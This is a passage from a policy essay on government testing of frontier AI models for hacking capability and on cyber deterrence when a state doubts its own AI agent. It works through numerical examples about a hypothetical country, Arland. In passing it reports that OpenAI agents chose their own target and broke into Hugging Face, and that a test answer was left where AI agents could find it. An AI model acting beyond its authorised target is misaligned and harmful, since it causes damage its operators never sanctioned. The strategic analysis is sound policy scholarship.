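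The US AI testing agency has had trouble keeping senior staff. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Much of the skill in elicitation comes from working with models, so a testing team can lose some of its ability to measure them when experienced staff leave.

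In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter that open findings help other researchers and that the centre had exposed security weaknesses in Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt hasn't been total, since the centre and Britain's AISI issued a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which they updated in August. A cyber command inside the government can presumably still ask for the results, but allies and outside researchers have fewer government figures to compare with the companies' own.

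### Britain's arrangement

AISI belongs to the British government's science ministry. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that corresponds to the NSA. Axios reported that the two are close enough that in April the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through AISI. In Britain, a civilian institute that publishes its results has thus also given the intelligence services access to a restricted model, whereas the American order puts an intelligence agency in charge of the tests.

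The British arrangement lets officials compare what they hear in secret with figures that outsiders have been able to criticise. It also depends on a foreign company and a foreign government. When the White House finished its framework, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and Britain didn't respond when Axios asked. AISI presumably has access to Mythos Preview for evaluation, and that access would be a weak basis for planning an operation.

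### How governments lose access

The Defense Department gave Anthropic a supply chain designation after the company refused to relax its limits on certain military uses. Trump and the defence secretary gave the government six months to phase out the company's tools. In April, while those efforts continued, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing how to deploy Mythos Preview in federal agencies. A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action against the company, and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, obtained exceptions that let it keep working with the model during the lawsuit.

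Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CISA still had no access to it, although the company had briefed the agency on what the model could do. According to Axios, the NSA was already using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Under the June order, the head of CISA advises on which models count as dangerously capable at hacking. If the order had been in force in April, the head of CISA would have had to rely on other people's accounts of Mythos Preview, the most important example.

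A shortage of computing power can restrict access too. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, and some officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. A state that relies on a hosted model shares the supplier's chips with other customers, perhaps when it wants to run several hundred agents at once.

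In June, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, including Mythos 5. Anthropic pulled back their release, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* relies on two anonymous sources, one of whom said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A US official told a journalist that the NSA's red teams, who attack the government's own systems to test them, had been authorised to use Mythos only through Anthropic's early-access programme. According to GovConWire, the Commerce Department later let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 but did not give its criteria for choosing them. The administration had lifted the restrictions that affected the NSA by late August.

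A supplier can cut off a state's access to a model, but in this case a government cut off part of its own intelligence service, apparently as a side effect of keeping the model from foreigners. Governments are also more likely to impose such controls in a crisis, when the state most wants the model. A directive in June told American agencies to obtain models from several suppliers so that they wouldn't depend on one. That reduces the danger but adds work. If Arland wants a reserve model it can rely on, its command has to build and test a scaffold for that model too, and keep both scaffolds up to date.

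### What thirty days can establish

Even if a developer hands over a model for the full 30 days, the NSA's testers can more easily show that it has crossed the threshold than that it hasn't. A few genuine successes at hard enough tasks are sufficient to designate it. Failures show only that the methods the testers tried didn't work, since a score is usually a lower bound on the model's capability.

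OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that a month can be long enough for a positive finding, since the company went from its first warning to its Critical rating in 25 days. But OpenAI was testing its own model with its own experts. Palisade Research's work on the high school puzzles of InterCode-CTF took five weeks, longer than the order's access period. The NSA could save time, though, by reusing scaffolds from earlier models and asking the developer for help.

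Extra money buys more runs, but it does less to speed up the work of learning from them. Suppose Arland's testers need three days to run a batch of attempts, read the records and improve the scaffold, so they can do this ten times in 30 days. They start at a 30 per cent success rate on the practice network, where the best possible team would reach 85 per cent. If each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, they finish at about 66 per cent. With the 90 days in the rejected version of the order, they would have reached about 83 per cent. Real progress is less regular, and a new technique published six months later could raise the 85 per cent limit.

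The tested model may also differ from the one eventually released, because the order covers models still under development. On AISI's industrial range, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded where the first had failed. If the developer keeps training a model after handing it over, the government's score may be out of date by release.

The government can deal with much of this by testing again. CAISI's agreements allow it to assess models after release, and the NSA can rerun its benchmark on any model it can still use. The order doesn't require retesting. A test every three months, with the best scaffold available at the time, would show how much of a model's capability testers had missed in the first 30 days. It would also give the NSA a rough idea of how much to trust its next 30-day result.

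A minister can learn very little about an operation from a designation alone. It means that a model has passed a threshold, so a model that barely passed has the same label as one that far exceeded it. To judge whether the trains will stop, Arland's minister needs the success rate, the test conditions and some estimate for the stages the test left out.

The NSA's other work with Mythos is more directly relevant to that. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the agency is using the model experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to assess how well the model can find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. These trials use the agency's knowledge of real targets, which no outside tester has, and can run for longer than 30 days. The NSA could learn a good deal from them about its chances of getting into target networks,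 but little about the later stages of an operation.

### The case for secret tests

Models can learn the answers to a widely distributed test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, argues that governments therefore need their own. Scale and CAISSI produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale tried to ensure no model had seen, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale has an interest in selling more such tests, but OpenAI's suspicion about Astra and the public ExploitBench supports Fenkell's point.

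Secrecy also keeps information from rivals. A published threshold would show China roughly what the NSA considers dangerous, and Chinese developers could measure their own models against it. If the NSA modeled a test range on a particular Chinese network, publishing the design would reveal the agency's interest in that network and how much it knew about it.

These are good reasons to hide the questions and the ranges, but weaker reasons to hide everything else. Scale withheld DualChem's data from the models but disclosed its subjects, its size and the best models' accuracy, about 67 per cent. The NSA too could disclose how many attempts it allows, how large its token budget is and whether it tries several scaffolds. Outsiders could then judge, without seeing the tasks, whether a model's failure was good evidence that it lacked the capability.

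### The case for outside checks

A secret test can contain the same mistakes as a public one, with fewer people able to find them. Because Meta had published its hacking tests, Google's Glazunov and Brand could show how badly the tests underrated the models. They also found a flaw that made some of the tasks too easy. CAISI once left a test answer where AI agents could find it. If the NSA's benchmark underrated models as Meta's did, the agency might leave a dangerous model undesignated, and the people best placed to notice the fault would not have clearance to see the test.

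Developers can't easily correct the NSA either. The Next Web objects that companies have no public way to evaluate or challenge the benchmarks and thresholds. A company that knew its model could do better than it scored might tell the agency, but it may not know the score and may prefer to avoid the label.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's national security centre, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. They work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models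 they would assess. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

These centres would be more independent of developers than the auditors companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord, since a company can replace an auditor it pays. They would be less independent of the NSA, because several already work with the agencies setting up the tests, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors. A centre that hopes for another contract may hesitate to report that its sponsor's benchmark is badly designed.

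Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost. If the assessor spent a week of the 30 days reviewing each model's results, Arland's testers would have time for seven rounds of improvement instead of ten, and in the earlier example would finish at about 59 per cent rather than 66. The assessor could avoid most of that loss by examining the benchmark before any model arrives. It could check for leaked answers and unintended shortcuts, then have a separate team try to beat the NSA's score on a model both teams already know. If the second team did much better, the NSA would learn that its methods were missing something and could correct them before the next developer handed over a model.

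## Whether a state that doubts its own capability can deter

Deterrence depends on what the rival believes, so Arland's warning that it will stop its neighbour's trains could work even if its AI agent would have failed to stop them. Arland's private doubts might therefore seem not to matter.

Martin Libicki argues in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (2018) that American doubts about a retaliatory cyberattack can weaken deterrence, but only by affecting what a potential aggressor believes. An aggressor who guesses that the Americans have these doubts may conclude that they will never use a weapon with such uncertain effects. This weakens the threat even if the weapon would have worked. Most other writers on cyber deterrence ask what a rival knows, or what a state should reveal, so their arguments need extending to a state that is unsure of its own capability.

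### When Arland would carry out its threat

Suppose the neighbour ignores the warning and crosses the border, and Arland's minister has to decide whether to attack the railway. Let *q* be Arland's own estimate of the chance of success, *V* the value of success, *F* the cost of a visible failure and *K* the cost of acting, which Arland pays either way. The minister will go ahead only if

*qV* ≥ (1 − *q*)*F* + *K*.

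*V* might include delaying the invasion and showing other rivals that Arland keeps its word. *F* might include the embarrassment and whatever the neighbour learns from the failed attempt. *K* includes the access that Arland uses up and the risk that the neighbour retaliates. If *V* is 10, *F* is 4 and *K* is 3, the minister needs a *q* of at least 0.5. At 0.4, she would expect a benefit of 4 and a loss of 5.4.

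Arland's estimates of the railway operation's chance of success range from 4 to 61 per cent. One adviser could put the chance above 50 per cent and another well below it. The neighbour may not know which adviser the minister will believe.

An attack can also fail by doing too much. Libicki argues that a reprisal must be painful enough to matter but still in proportion to the offence. If its effects are very uncertain, a government may reject it because it might be too weak or too harsh. Suppose Arland sees a 30 per cent chance of delaying only a few trains and a 30 per cent chance of cutting the ventilation in a crowded tunnel. Then *q* is only 0.4, although the agent's attack would have some effect every time.

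### What the neighbour expects

The neighbour would gain 8 by attacking. It expects to lose 20 if Arland carries out its threat and the operation works, and it gives the operation a 60 per cent chance of working. If it is certain that Arland would act, its expected loss is 0.6 × 20, or 12, so it does not attack. If it thinks Arland is only 50 per cent likely to act, its expected loss is 6 and it attacks. Arland's threat deters the neighbour only if the neighbour puts the chance of Arland acting at two-thirds or more.

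In both cases the neighbour has the same opinion of Arland's agent. Its figure of 60 per cent would be high enough for Arland's minister to approve the operation if she agreed with it, but the neighbour attacks because it suspects that she doesn't. Henry Kissinger defined deterrence as the product of capability, will and the rival's belief in both (cited in Holmes 2020, *Article Review 145*). Self-uncertainty links the first two, because a minister who doubts the capability is less willing to use it.

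Even without spies, a neighbour can suspect that a state doubts its own AI capability. It can read published research on how badly tests measure AI models, or notice that its own cyber command has trouble measuring them too.

How much deterrence Arland loses depends on how well its doubts predict which attacks would fail. Suppose its attacks would work 80 per cent of the time when it feels confident and 40 per cent when it doesn't, and the neighbour thinks Arland is equally likely to be confident or doubtful. The overall chance of success is still 60 per cent, but Arland holds back only the weaker attacks. The neighbour's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 20, or 8, which equals what it would gain. A state that judges its own weapons well therefore loses less deterrence by hesitating. A cyber command with a large elicitation gap judges them badly, and will hold back many attacks that would have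 worked.

### Ten attacks with one model

Arland could try to reduce the doubt by preparing attacks on ten targets instead of one. Suppose it gives each attack a 70 per cent chance of success. How much the extra attacks reduce the doubt depends on whether they would fail for separate reasons or for the same one.

| Why attacks fail | Chance that at least one works | Chance that all ten work |
|---|---|---|
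| Separate, independent reasons | Over 99.99% | 3% |
| One reason common to all | 70% | 70% |

Arland can expect seven successes on average in both cases, but its minister may order the attacks in one case and not the other. Suppose one success would be enough to give Arland the full value of 10, and preparing and launching ten attacks costs 6 instead of 3. The minister then needs a 71 per cent chance that at least one will work. She would order the attacks if their failures were independent, but would narrowly decide against them if the failures had a common cause, because the chance would then be 70 per cent. If Arland needed all ten to work, for example to close every line at once, a common cause would raise its chance of success from 3 per cent to 70 per cent.

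A common cause of failure also gives the neighbour more reason to hope that all of Arland's attacks will fail. Libicki points out that leaders tempted to take on the United States have to be optimists, and can tell themselves an unpredictable attack won't work. He concludes that if two threats have the same expected damage, the more predictable one should deter more. The chance that all ten of Arland's attacks fail is about one in 170,000 if the failures are independent, but three in ten if they have a common cause, which is high enough that an optimist might count on it.

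If Arland runs every attack with the same AI model, most of its doubt concerns things that all ten attacks share. The model may lack a skill that every attack needs, the scaffold may work poorly against live defenders, or the supplier may cut off the service. This is the common-mode error that worried nuclear planners. The attacks are still partly independent because each target has its own passwords and equipment, so the true figures lie between the two rows of the table.

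Arland could raise the chance that at least one attack works to 91 per cent by running five of the attacks with one model and five with another, if the two models failed for unrelated reasons. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, and a defence against AI agents in general might stop both.

### Bluffing

Arland could make the threat anyway and hope that the neighbour doesn't test it. Unlike an ordinary bluffer, who knows he can't carry out his threat, Arland doesn't know whether it can. Its officials can therefore sound quite sincere, but they cannot offer proof of the capability.

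Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, explain that even a state confident in its capability has trouble proving a cyber threat, because the details that would convince the target usually let it fix the vulnerability the attack would exploit. A vague threat doesn't reveal those details, but the target can't tell it from a casual bluff. Vagueness does give a weak state some deterrence by letting it pass for a stronger or more determined one.

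This protection depends on what share of the other states would carry out their threats. Suppose the neighbour can't tell which threatening states would act. If three in four would, it expects to lose 9 by attacking any of them, and all the threats deter it. If only half would, it expects to lose 6, and none of the threats deter it, even those from states with good reason for confidence. Widespread reliance on AI agents, which Gartzke and Lindsay did not have in mind, could lower that share, because more governments would privately doubt their own threats.

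A state also loses credibility when its bluff fails. Libicki expects that each time the United States passes up a chance to retaliate, aggressors will form a more realistic view of what it would do. Knowing this, a minister who has made a public threat may feel bound to act. If she would lose 2 by backing down, the chance of success she needs falls from 50 to 36 per cent. That could make her threat believable, but a loss of 2 would not be enough if the operation were very likely to fail. With a 10 per cent chance of success, Arland would expect to lose 5.6 by attacking the railway. The minister would go ahead only if she would lose more than that by backing down, and she would then be committed to an attack that she expected to fail.

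### Rivals who overrate the threat

The neighbour may overestimate Arland's agent. If it thinks the operation has a 90 per cent chance of working, an even chance that Arland would act is enough to deter it, because its expected loss is 9.

States do benefit from such reputations. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained some general deterrence, meaning caution among possible challengers in ordinary times, from the exposure of Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks of NSA secrets, though American officials wanted neither. Appearances can mislead specialists too. Holmes recounts the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, with missiles and antennae crowded on deck, looked more formidable than superior American ones. News about what American AI models can do may likewise make other countries' leaders cautious, regardless of what the NSA has managed to do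 with those models.

A rival can check a reputation of this kind more easily than it could inspect a warship. If Arland uses a model that anyone can download, the neighbour can run the same model against its own railway, with the real equipment and night-shift staff. It may then have a better estimate of Arland's chances than Arland does, although it would still have to guess which scaffold Arland uses.

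A frightening reputation can also weaken a state's cyber threat by prompting others to improve their defences. Libicki argues that in the long run a cyber threat can be no greater than the cost of reducing the risk to a tolerable level, because a rational country that feared it enough would pay for better security. An air force faces this problem less, since strengthening every bridge in a country is much harder than updating its software. If Arland's boasts persuade the neighbour to hire a better night shift, the agent will be less likely to succeed.

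### Vague threats

A government can threaten without saying what it will do. Libicki notes that a president need not promise to take down a particular power grid, as long as the other country understands that the United States might respond in any of several ways. After making such a threat, Arland could attack whichever target looks weakest at the time, perhaps the badly run port instead of the railway.

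Suppose the neighbour knows that Arland has five possible targets, all equally painful to lose, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Arland will feel confident about any given one. If Arland's confidence in each is independent of the others, the chance that it feels confident about at least one is 83 per cent, above the two-thirds needed to deter the neighbour. But if its confidence in all five depends on the same doubt about the same model, the chance is still only 30 per cent, and the neighbour attacks.

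Some vague threats hardly depend on the attacker's ability. Libicki observes in *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* that suggesting someone has corrupted a target's data can make the target distrust that data. A railway operator that no longer trusts its signalling records might run fewer trains while it checks them. The target would probably take such hints less seriously after the first few checks found nothing.

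Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War deterrence theory, described a "threat that leaves something to chance". Neither side in a nuclear crisis could credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy both, but either could take steps, such as moving ships towards a confrontation, that raised the risk of war starting by accident or miscalculation. The rival might back down to avoid that risk, even if it believed nobody would deliberately choose war.

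This kind of threat may suit an uncertain state, because the threatener doesn't have to know what will happen, but it would help Arland only if there were some chance of damage far beyond what Arland intended. In a nuclear crisis nobody doubted that the weapons would do terrible damage if war came, whereas the most likely surprise in a cyber operation is that nothing happens. A 10 per cent chance of losing 100 would give the neighbour an expected loss of 10, enough to deter it. After OpenAI's agents chose their own target and broke into Hugging Face, such a chance might seem plausible. Arland would still have to decide to start the agent, and it would face retaliation for whatever the agent did. If fear of retaliation raised *K* from 3 to 8, the minister would need an 86 per cent chance of success before she gave the order.

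### Showing part of the capability

Arland could try to show what it can do. Libicki's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (2013), a report for the US defence secretary's office, considers how a state might do this and warns that it could backfire. According to ClearanceJobs' *Hacking for changing could revealing cyber capabilities prevent cyber war* (2013), the report says that such a display would declare that a state has a capability, suggest that it might use it in particular circumstances, and indicate that using it would really hurt. The most obvious display is to break into a rival's network, leave a calling card and hope that someone tells the rival's leaders.

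A calling card in the railway's network would show only that Arland had found a way in, not that it could stay hidden through a crisis or stop the trains. Libicki adds that a successful attack shows only what a state can do to that system by that method, and that the damage the state can credibly threaten changes as the target adjusts.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, suggest that a state should conceal a capability that it couldn't replace and that a rival could cheaply counter, but can reveal one that isn't unique, especially if the rival will be slow to respond. In 1983 the Reagan administration disclosed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and changing the communications would have been expensive for the Soviet Union. Green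 and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, similarly conclude that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to signal a capability that they could duplicate.

AI might make more cyber capabilities replaceable. According to a War on the Rocks article, its argument about cyber coercion should hold for any technique that is both secret and costly. If a model can write new exploits for a few hundred dollars each, Arland can reveal one without losing much. It would lose much more by revealing railway access that a spy had spent two years arranging.

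A state can also show the effect and hide the method. Green and Long believe the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked while feeding it false information about how it worked. Arland could publish its agent's results on a practice network and keep the scaffold secret. The neighbour would learn something about the agent's skill, but nothing about Arland's access to the railway.

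All this advice assumes that the state knows its own capability. Holmes comes closer to addressing a state's uncertainty about its own weapons in his review of Green and Long's 2020 article. He warns that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly, or not work at all, if its owner can never practise with it under realistic conditions. Arland might therefore hide its agent so carefully that neither the neighbour nor its own minister has much reason to believe it works.

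### Backing the threat with other weapons

Arland can also rely on means it understands better. The United States says it will answer cyberattacks with whatever instruments of power are appropriate. Gartzke and Lindsay read this policy as a way to make up for weak credibility in cyberspace with forces that still work after a rival has seen them.

Suppose that whenever Arland decided against the cyber operation, it would instead impose sanctions that caused the neighbour a loss of 5. If the neighbour sees an even chance of each response, its expected loss is 6 from the operation and 2.5 from the sanctions, and the total of 8.5 is just enough to deter it. Doubt about an AI agent would then matter much less, but the agent would also add much less to deterrence. A country that already fears a long air campaign, for example, would probably not be deterred much more by a threat to its trains.

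Adding a cyber option can even weaken a threat. Libicki warns that a rival may take talk of cyberattacks as a sign that the threatening state is no longer considering harsher responses. Suppose Arland was once certain to answer an invasion with a blockade that would inflict a loss of 10 on the neighbour, enough to deter it. Now the neighbour thinks Arland is equally likely to choose the railway attack instead, and gives that attack only a 20 per cent chance of working. The neighbour's expected loss falls to 7, and it invades. Arland could avoid this by making clear that it would carry out the railway attack in addition to the blockade.

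Libicki concludes that the United States should probably brandish cyberattacks only against aggression that comes through cyberspace. The reprisal is then easier to match to the offence, and the aggressor can't be sure its own attack will work either. If the neighbour stood to gain 8 from a cyberattack that had a 60 per cent chance of working, its expected gain would be 4.8. The doubtful threat, which carried an expected loss of 6 and failed to prevent an invasion, would be enough to prevent this cyberattack.

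### Strength that a state does not know it has

A capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warships harassed the Soviet submarine B-59 without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The Soviet navy knew about the torpedo and could have told the Americans, but a state that underrates its own AI model can't reveal a capability it doesn't know it has.

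Suppose Arland's command puts the chance of success at 40 per cent when it is really 70. The minister expects to lose 1.4 by attacking, so she would not attack, although Arland would actually gain 2.8 on average. If the neighbour can predict her decision, it can invade safely, even if it has tested the same model and knows that the attack on its railway would probably work. An overlooked capability might still deter a neighbour that wrongly assumed Arland knew about it.

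Bargaining models of war, which Gartzke and Lindsay draw on, explain some wars by the two sides' different expectations of who would win. These models usually assume that each side knows its own strength and has reasons to hide or exaggerate it. If both told the truth, they could often agree on a settlement that each preferred to fighting. Arland's case fits these models less well, because Arland could honestly report its estimate of 40 per cent and still be wrong. If one of its engineers improved the scaffold two weeks into the war, Arland would discover that it could stop the trains, but too late to prevent the invasion.

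Gartzke and Lindsay examine the opposite mistake, in which a state overestimates its own capability. They consider a state that has secretly hacked a rival's nuclear command system. The rival keeps making threats because it doesn't know its deterrent no longer works, and the hacker can't reveal this without losing the advantage. Each side then has reason to stand firm in a crisis, which makes war more likely.

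Something similar could happen to Arland without anyone breaking into its systems. The neighbour might secretly tune its monitoring software to catch the model that Arland uses. Arland would still be confident and certain to act, but if the neighbour now gives the operation only a 10 per cent chance of success, it expects to lose just 2 and invades. If the neighbour warned Arland, it would avoid a war that neither wants, but Arland could then switch to another model. Gartzke and Lindsay add that an ally that trusts a protector whose deterrent has failed may take risks it would otherwise avoid. An ally that has read only Arland's test score could make the same mistake.

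### What AI changes in the sceptics' case

Many experts doubted that cyber threats could deter long before anyone worried about elicitation. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) quotes two official American documents. In 2017 a Defense Science Board task force said that nobody could buy cyber weapons and store them with confidence that they would work when needed. This is close to self-uncertainty, since it concerns the owner's confidence rather than the rival's. The Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy said that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation have little deterrent effect on their own.

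Libicki cites *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) for the view that cyber operations may coerce weakly because it is hard to know how much one country can hurt another. That difficulty affects both sides, so the argument also applies to a state's doubts about its own capability. Lonergan (2022) describes a more radical school, led by Richard Harknett and Michael Fischerkeller, which sees constant contact between rivals as an insurmountable obstacle to deterrence and wants states to operate continuously in cyberspace instead. A state that did so would depend less on untried threats, though it could hardly practise highly disruptive attacks regularly, such as stopping a neighbour's trains.

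Borghard and Lonergan (2023), in *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace*, argue that some of this scepticism is misplaced and blame it on the habit of borrowing models of punishment from nuclear strategy, which suit cyberspace poorly. Deterrence by denial particularly suits a state that is unsure of its own capability. Arland can't rehearse an attack on the neighbour's railway, but with the operator's permission it can run its agent against its own railway and repair the weaknesses the agent finds. It would still have to wonder whether the neighbour had a better scaffold.

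Much less has been written about states' uncertainty over their own AI capability. In 2025, Lohn reviewed 48 propositions about cyber conflict, including that deterrence is difficult and that effects are hard to predict, and gave what he called preliminary assessments of how AI might change each one. Bahrami and colleagues argue more boldly that the old limits on cyber operations came from how much human operators could do, so AI could turn these operations into strategic weapons by making them faster, more damaging and easier to control. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows the upper limits of what AI agents can do, but treat this mainly as a problem for people who write policies and standards.

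States' ignorance of their own capability undermines part of the case Bahrami and colleagues make about deterrence. They say that new benchmarks can track offensive cyber capability as rigorously as the military tracks missile ranges or warhead yields. But a better prompt can increase an AI system's capability, while it can't change a missile's range, and a benchmark score covers only part of an operation. Two of the five authors work for Dreadnode, a company that builds offensive AI agents and tests for them, so they have an interest in judging such measurements favorably.

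Their point about repetition is more promising. They say a strategic cyber weapon should be one that a state can rebuild and use again, and AI could help with that. Suppose Arland has only a 30 per cent chance of stopping the trains in one attempt. Three independent attempts would give it a 66 per cent chance, which would be enough for the minister to act if AI made all three together cost no more than one does now. The neighbour would then have reason to take the threat seriously, even knowing that each attempt would probably fail. But if the neighbour could detect the first attempt and lock Arland out, the second and third would add almost nothing.

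## Whether doubt leads to restraint or to risky trials

Arland's minister could order the attack on the railway, cancel it, or first send the agent into a smaller foreign network to see how it does. That last option is a *trial*, a limited operation that a state carries out on a real target mainly to learn what its system can do.

### Two predictions

On the restraint hypothesis, a state that doubts its cyber capability uses it less, for three reasons. First, leaders dislike unknown odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then a defence analyst, described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, although they have no reason to think the second offers worse odds. A minister with the same preference would choose an air strike with a known 30 per cent chance of success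 over a cyber operation whose chance might be anything from 4 to 61 per cent. Second, a failed operation can expose the method used. Third, an operation's effects may spread beyond the target. In 2017 the destructive program NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

Under the trials hypothesis, doubt leads a state to use its capability sooner, though on less important targets. A practice network can't show how the people defending a foreign network will react, so the state can only learn whether its capability works by using it in a real operation. Access to the target also expires while the state waits. Rivals are learning from their own operations, so a state that never tries its system may fall behind.

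The evidence that rivals are learning is suggestive at best. ynet's Hebrew article *חשד למתקפת סייבר סינית על ה-CIA* relays a New York Times report that hackers had breached unclassified systems at the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies. They apparently used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released to the public in July 2026 to help organisations defend themselves. Researchers had already linked it to dozens of attacks on companies. Early signs pointed to China, but one of them was the use of Artex, which anyone could have downloaded.

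### What a trial is worth

Suppose Arland gains 10 if an operation works and loses 8 if it fails. Arland believes the operation has a 40 per cent chance of working. Launching it now has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8, or −0.8, so Arland should not launch it.

Now suppose Arland could first run a trial that showed for certain whether the operation would work, and that running it would lower Arland's payoff by 2 whatever the result. Arland would go ahead only if the trial showed that the operation would work, which has a 40 per cent chance. The expected value of running the trial is then 0.4 × 10 − 2, or +2, so the doubt that ruled out the operation without a trial gives Arland a reason to run one.

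The trial may also reveal the method to defenders. If there is a 50 per cent chance that they notice the trial and make the method useless, the chance that the method works and stays hidden is 20 per cent. Arland gains 10 only in that case, so its expected gain is 2. That equals the cost of the trial, so the trial's net value falls to zero.

Arland's best choice depends on how strong its doubt is.

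| Belief that the operation would work | Launch now | Trial first, no risk of exposure | Trial first, 50% risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6.2 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 40% | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 7.0 | 2.5 |

At 10 per cent, Arland should do nothing, because even a perfect trial would probably have a discouraging result. At 90 per cent, it should launch without a trial. A trial with no risk of exposure is the best choice for beliefs between 20 and 75 per cent, but a 50 per cent risk of exposure narrows that range to between 40 and about 46 per cent. Both hypotheses can therefore be right about different states, since severe doubt favours restraint and moderate doubt favours trials if the state can keep them hidden.

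Real trials are also less informative than this one. Arland might try its agent on the badly run port before the railway. Suppose the trial would succeed 80 per cent of the time if the agent could also stop the trains, and 30 per cent of the time if it couldn't. A success would raise Arland's belief from 40 to 64 per cent, which is enough to launch, and a failure would lower it to 16. The information is worth about 1.8, slightly less than Arland would lose by running the trial even if nobody noticed it.

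A trial is worth more if many later operations depend on its result. Copies of one AI model share most of their weaknesses, so a single trial may settle a doubt about ten operations. If all ten had the payoffs in this example and would succeed or fail together, a perfect trial would have a net value of 38, and 18 even with a 50 per cent risk of exposing the method they all use. Exposure also does less harm where a model can quickly replace the exploit, though it cannot quickly replace the access to the railway. Trials are therefore more attractive than they were with hand-built cyber weapons.

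### Waiting for someone else to try

Economists have studied similar choices as "bandit" problems, named after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. A player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that might be better, and learns about the risky one only when somebody tries it. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris (1999) analysed what happens when several players face the same risky option and can see one another's results. Each player is tempted to leave the trials to the others, which Bolton and Harris call the free-rider effect. They also describe an opposing encouragement effect, where a player may run a trial now in the hope that good results will prompt others to run more, and that it can learn from those trials too.

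In the version that Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps published in 2005, a risky option succeeds occasionally if it is good and never if it is bad. A single success therefore proves that the option is good, while each failure adds to the doubt. If Arland starts with a 40 per cent belief that its method is workable, and a workable method succeeds in half of all trials, one failure lowers that belief to 25 per cent and a second to 14. After enough failures, it gives up. When all the players behave alike, they give up at the same level of doubt as one player alone would, although together they would gain by continuing. The encouragement effect disappears in this version.

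Free-riding can prevent a trial that would benefit both states. In a simple example, Arland and an ally have the same model and the same doubts, and either can run the perfect trial for 2 and share the result. Arland gains 2 by running the trial, but 4 if the ally runs it instead. If each gets only one chance to decide and neither knows what the other will do, each may run the trial with a probability of one half, which leaves a one-in-four chance that neither runs it.

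Waiting is less attractive when access may expire. Suppose the ally has a 70 per cent chance of running the trial within six months, and if it doesn't, Arland can still run its own. If Arland's railway plan were sure to survive, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2, or 3.4. But the plan has about a 40 per cent chance of surviving six months of repairs and password changes. That lowers the value of waiting to about 1.4, so Arland should run the trial now.

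States differ from the players in these models in two ways. The models assume that everyone sees every result, whereas states keep successful spying secret. A government that waits for others to experiment will mostly see the operations that defenders caught, so it may conclude that AI agents are easier to detect than they are. The models also assume that one player's success does not harm another, but between rivals it can. Katherine Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told a House committee in April that states that adopted AI first would gain advantages over "fast followers". If she is right, rivals have less reason to wait than allies do. But a rival that waits also avoids failed trials and can copy any method that becomes public, and officials seeking money for AI have little reason to mention these benefits.

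### A wargame on cyber exploits

The best experimental evidence on how doubt affects decisions comes from a wargame about nuclear crises, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). In total, 580 people played in 115 teams at eleven sites, including military colleges and universities in several countries. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed part of the team's territory. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

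The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings: that it had an exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command system, that the neighbour had one against its system, that both were true, or that neither was. The exploit had a high probability of success and would stop nuclear launches, but nobody knew for how long. Briefings that described a team's own weakness used nearly identical words.

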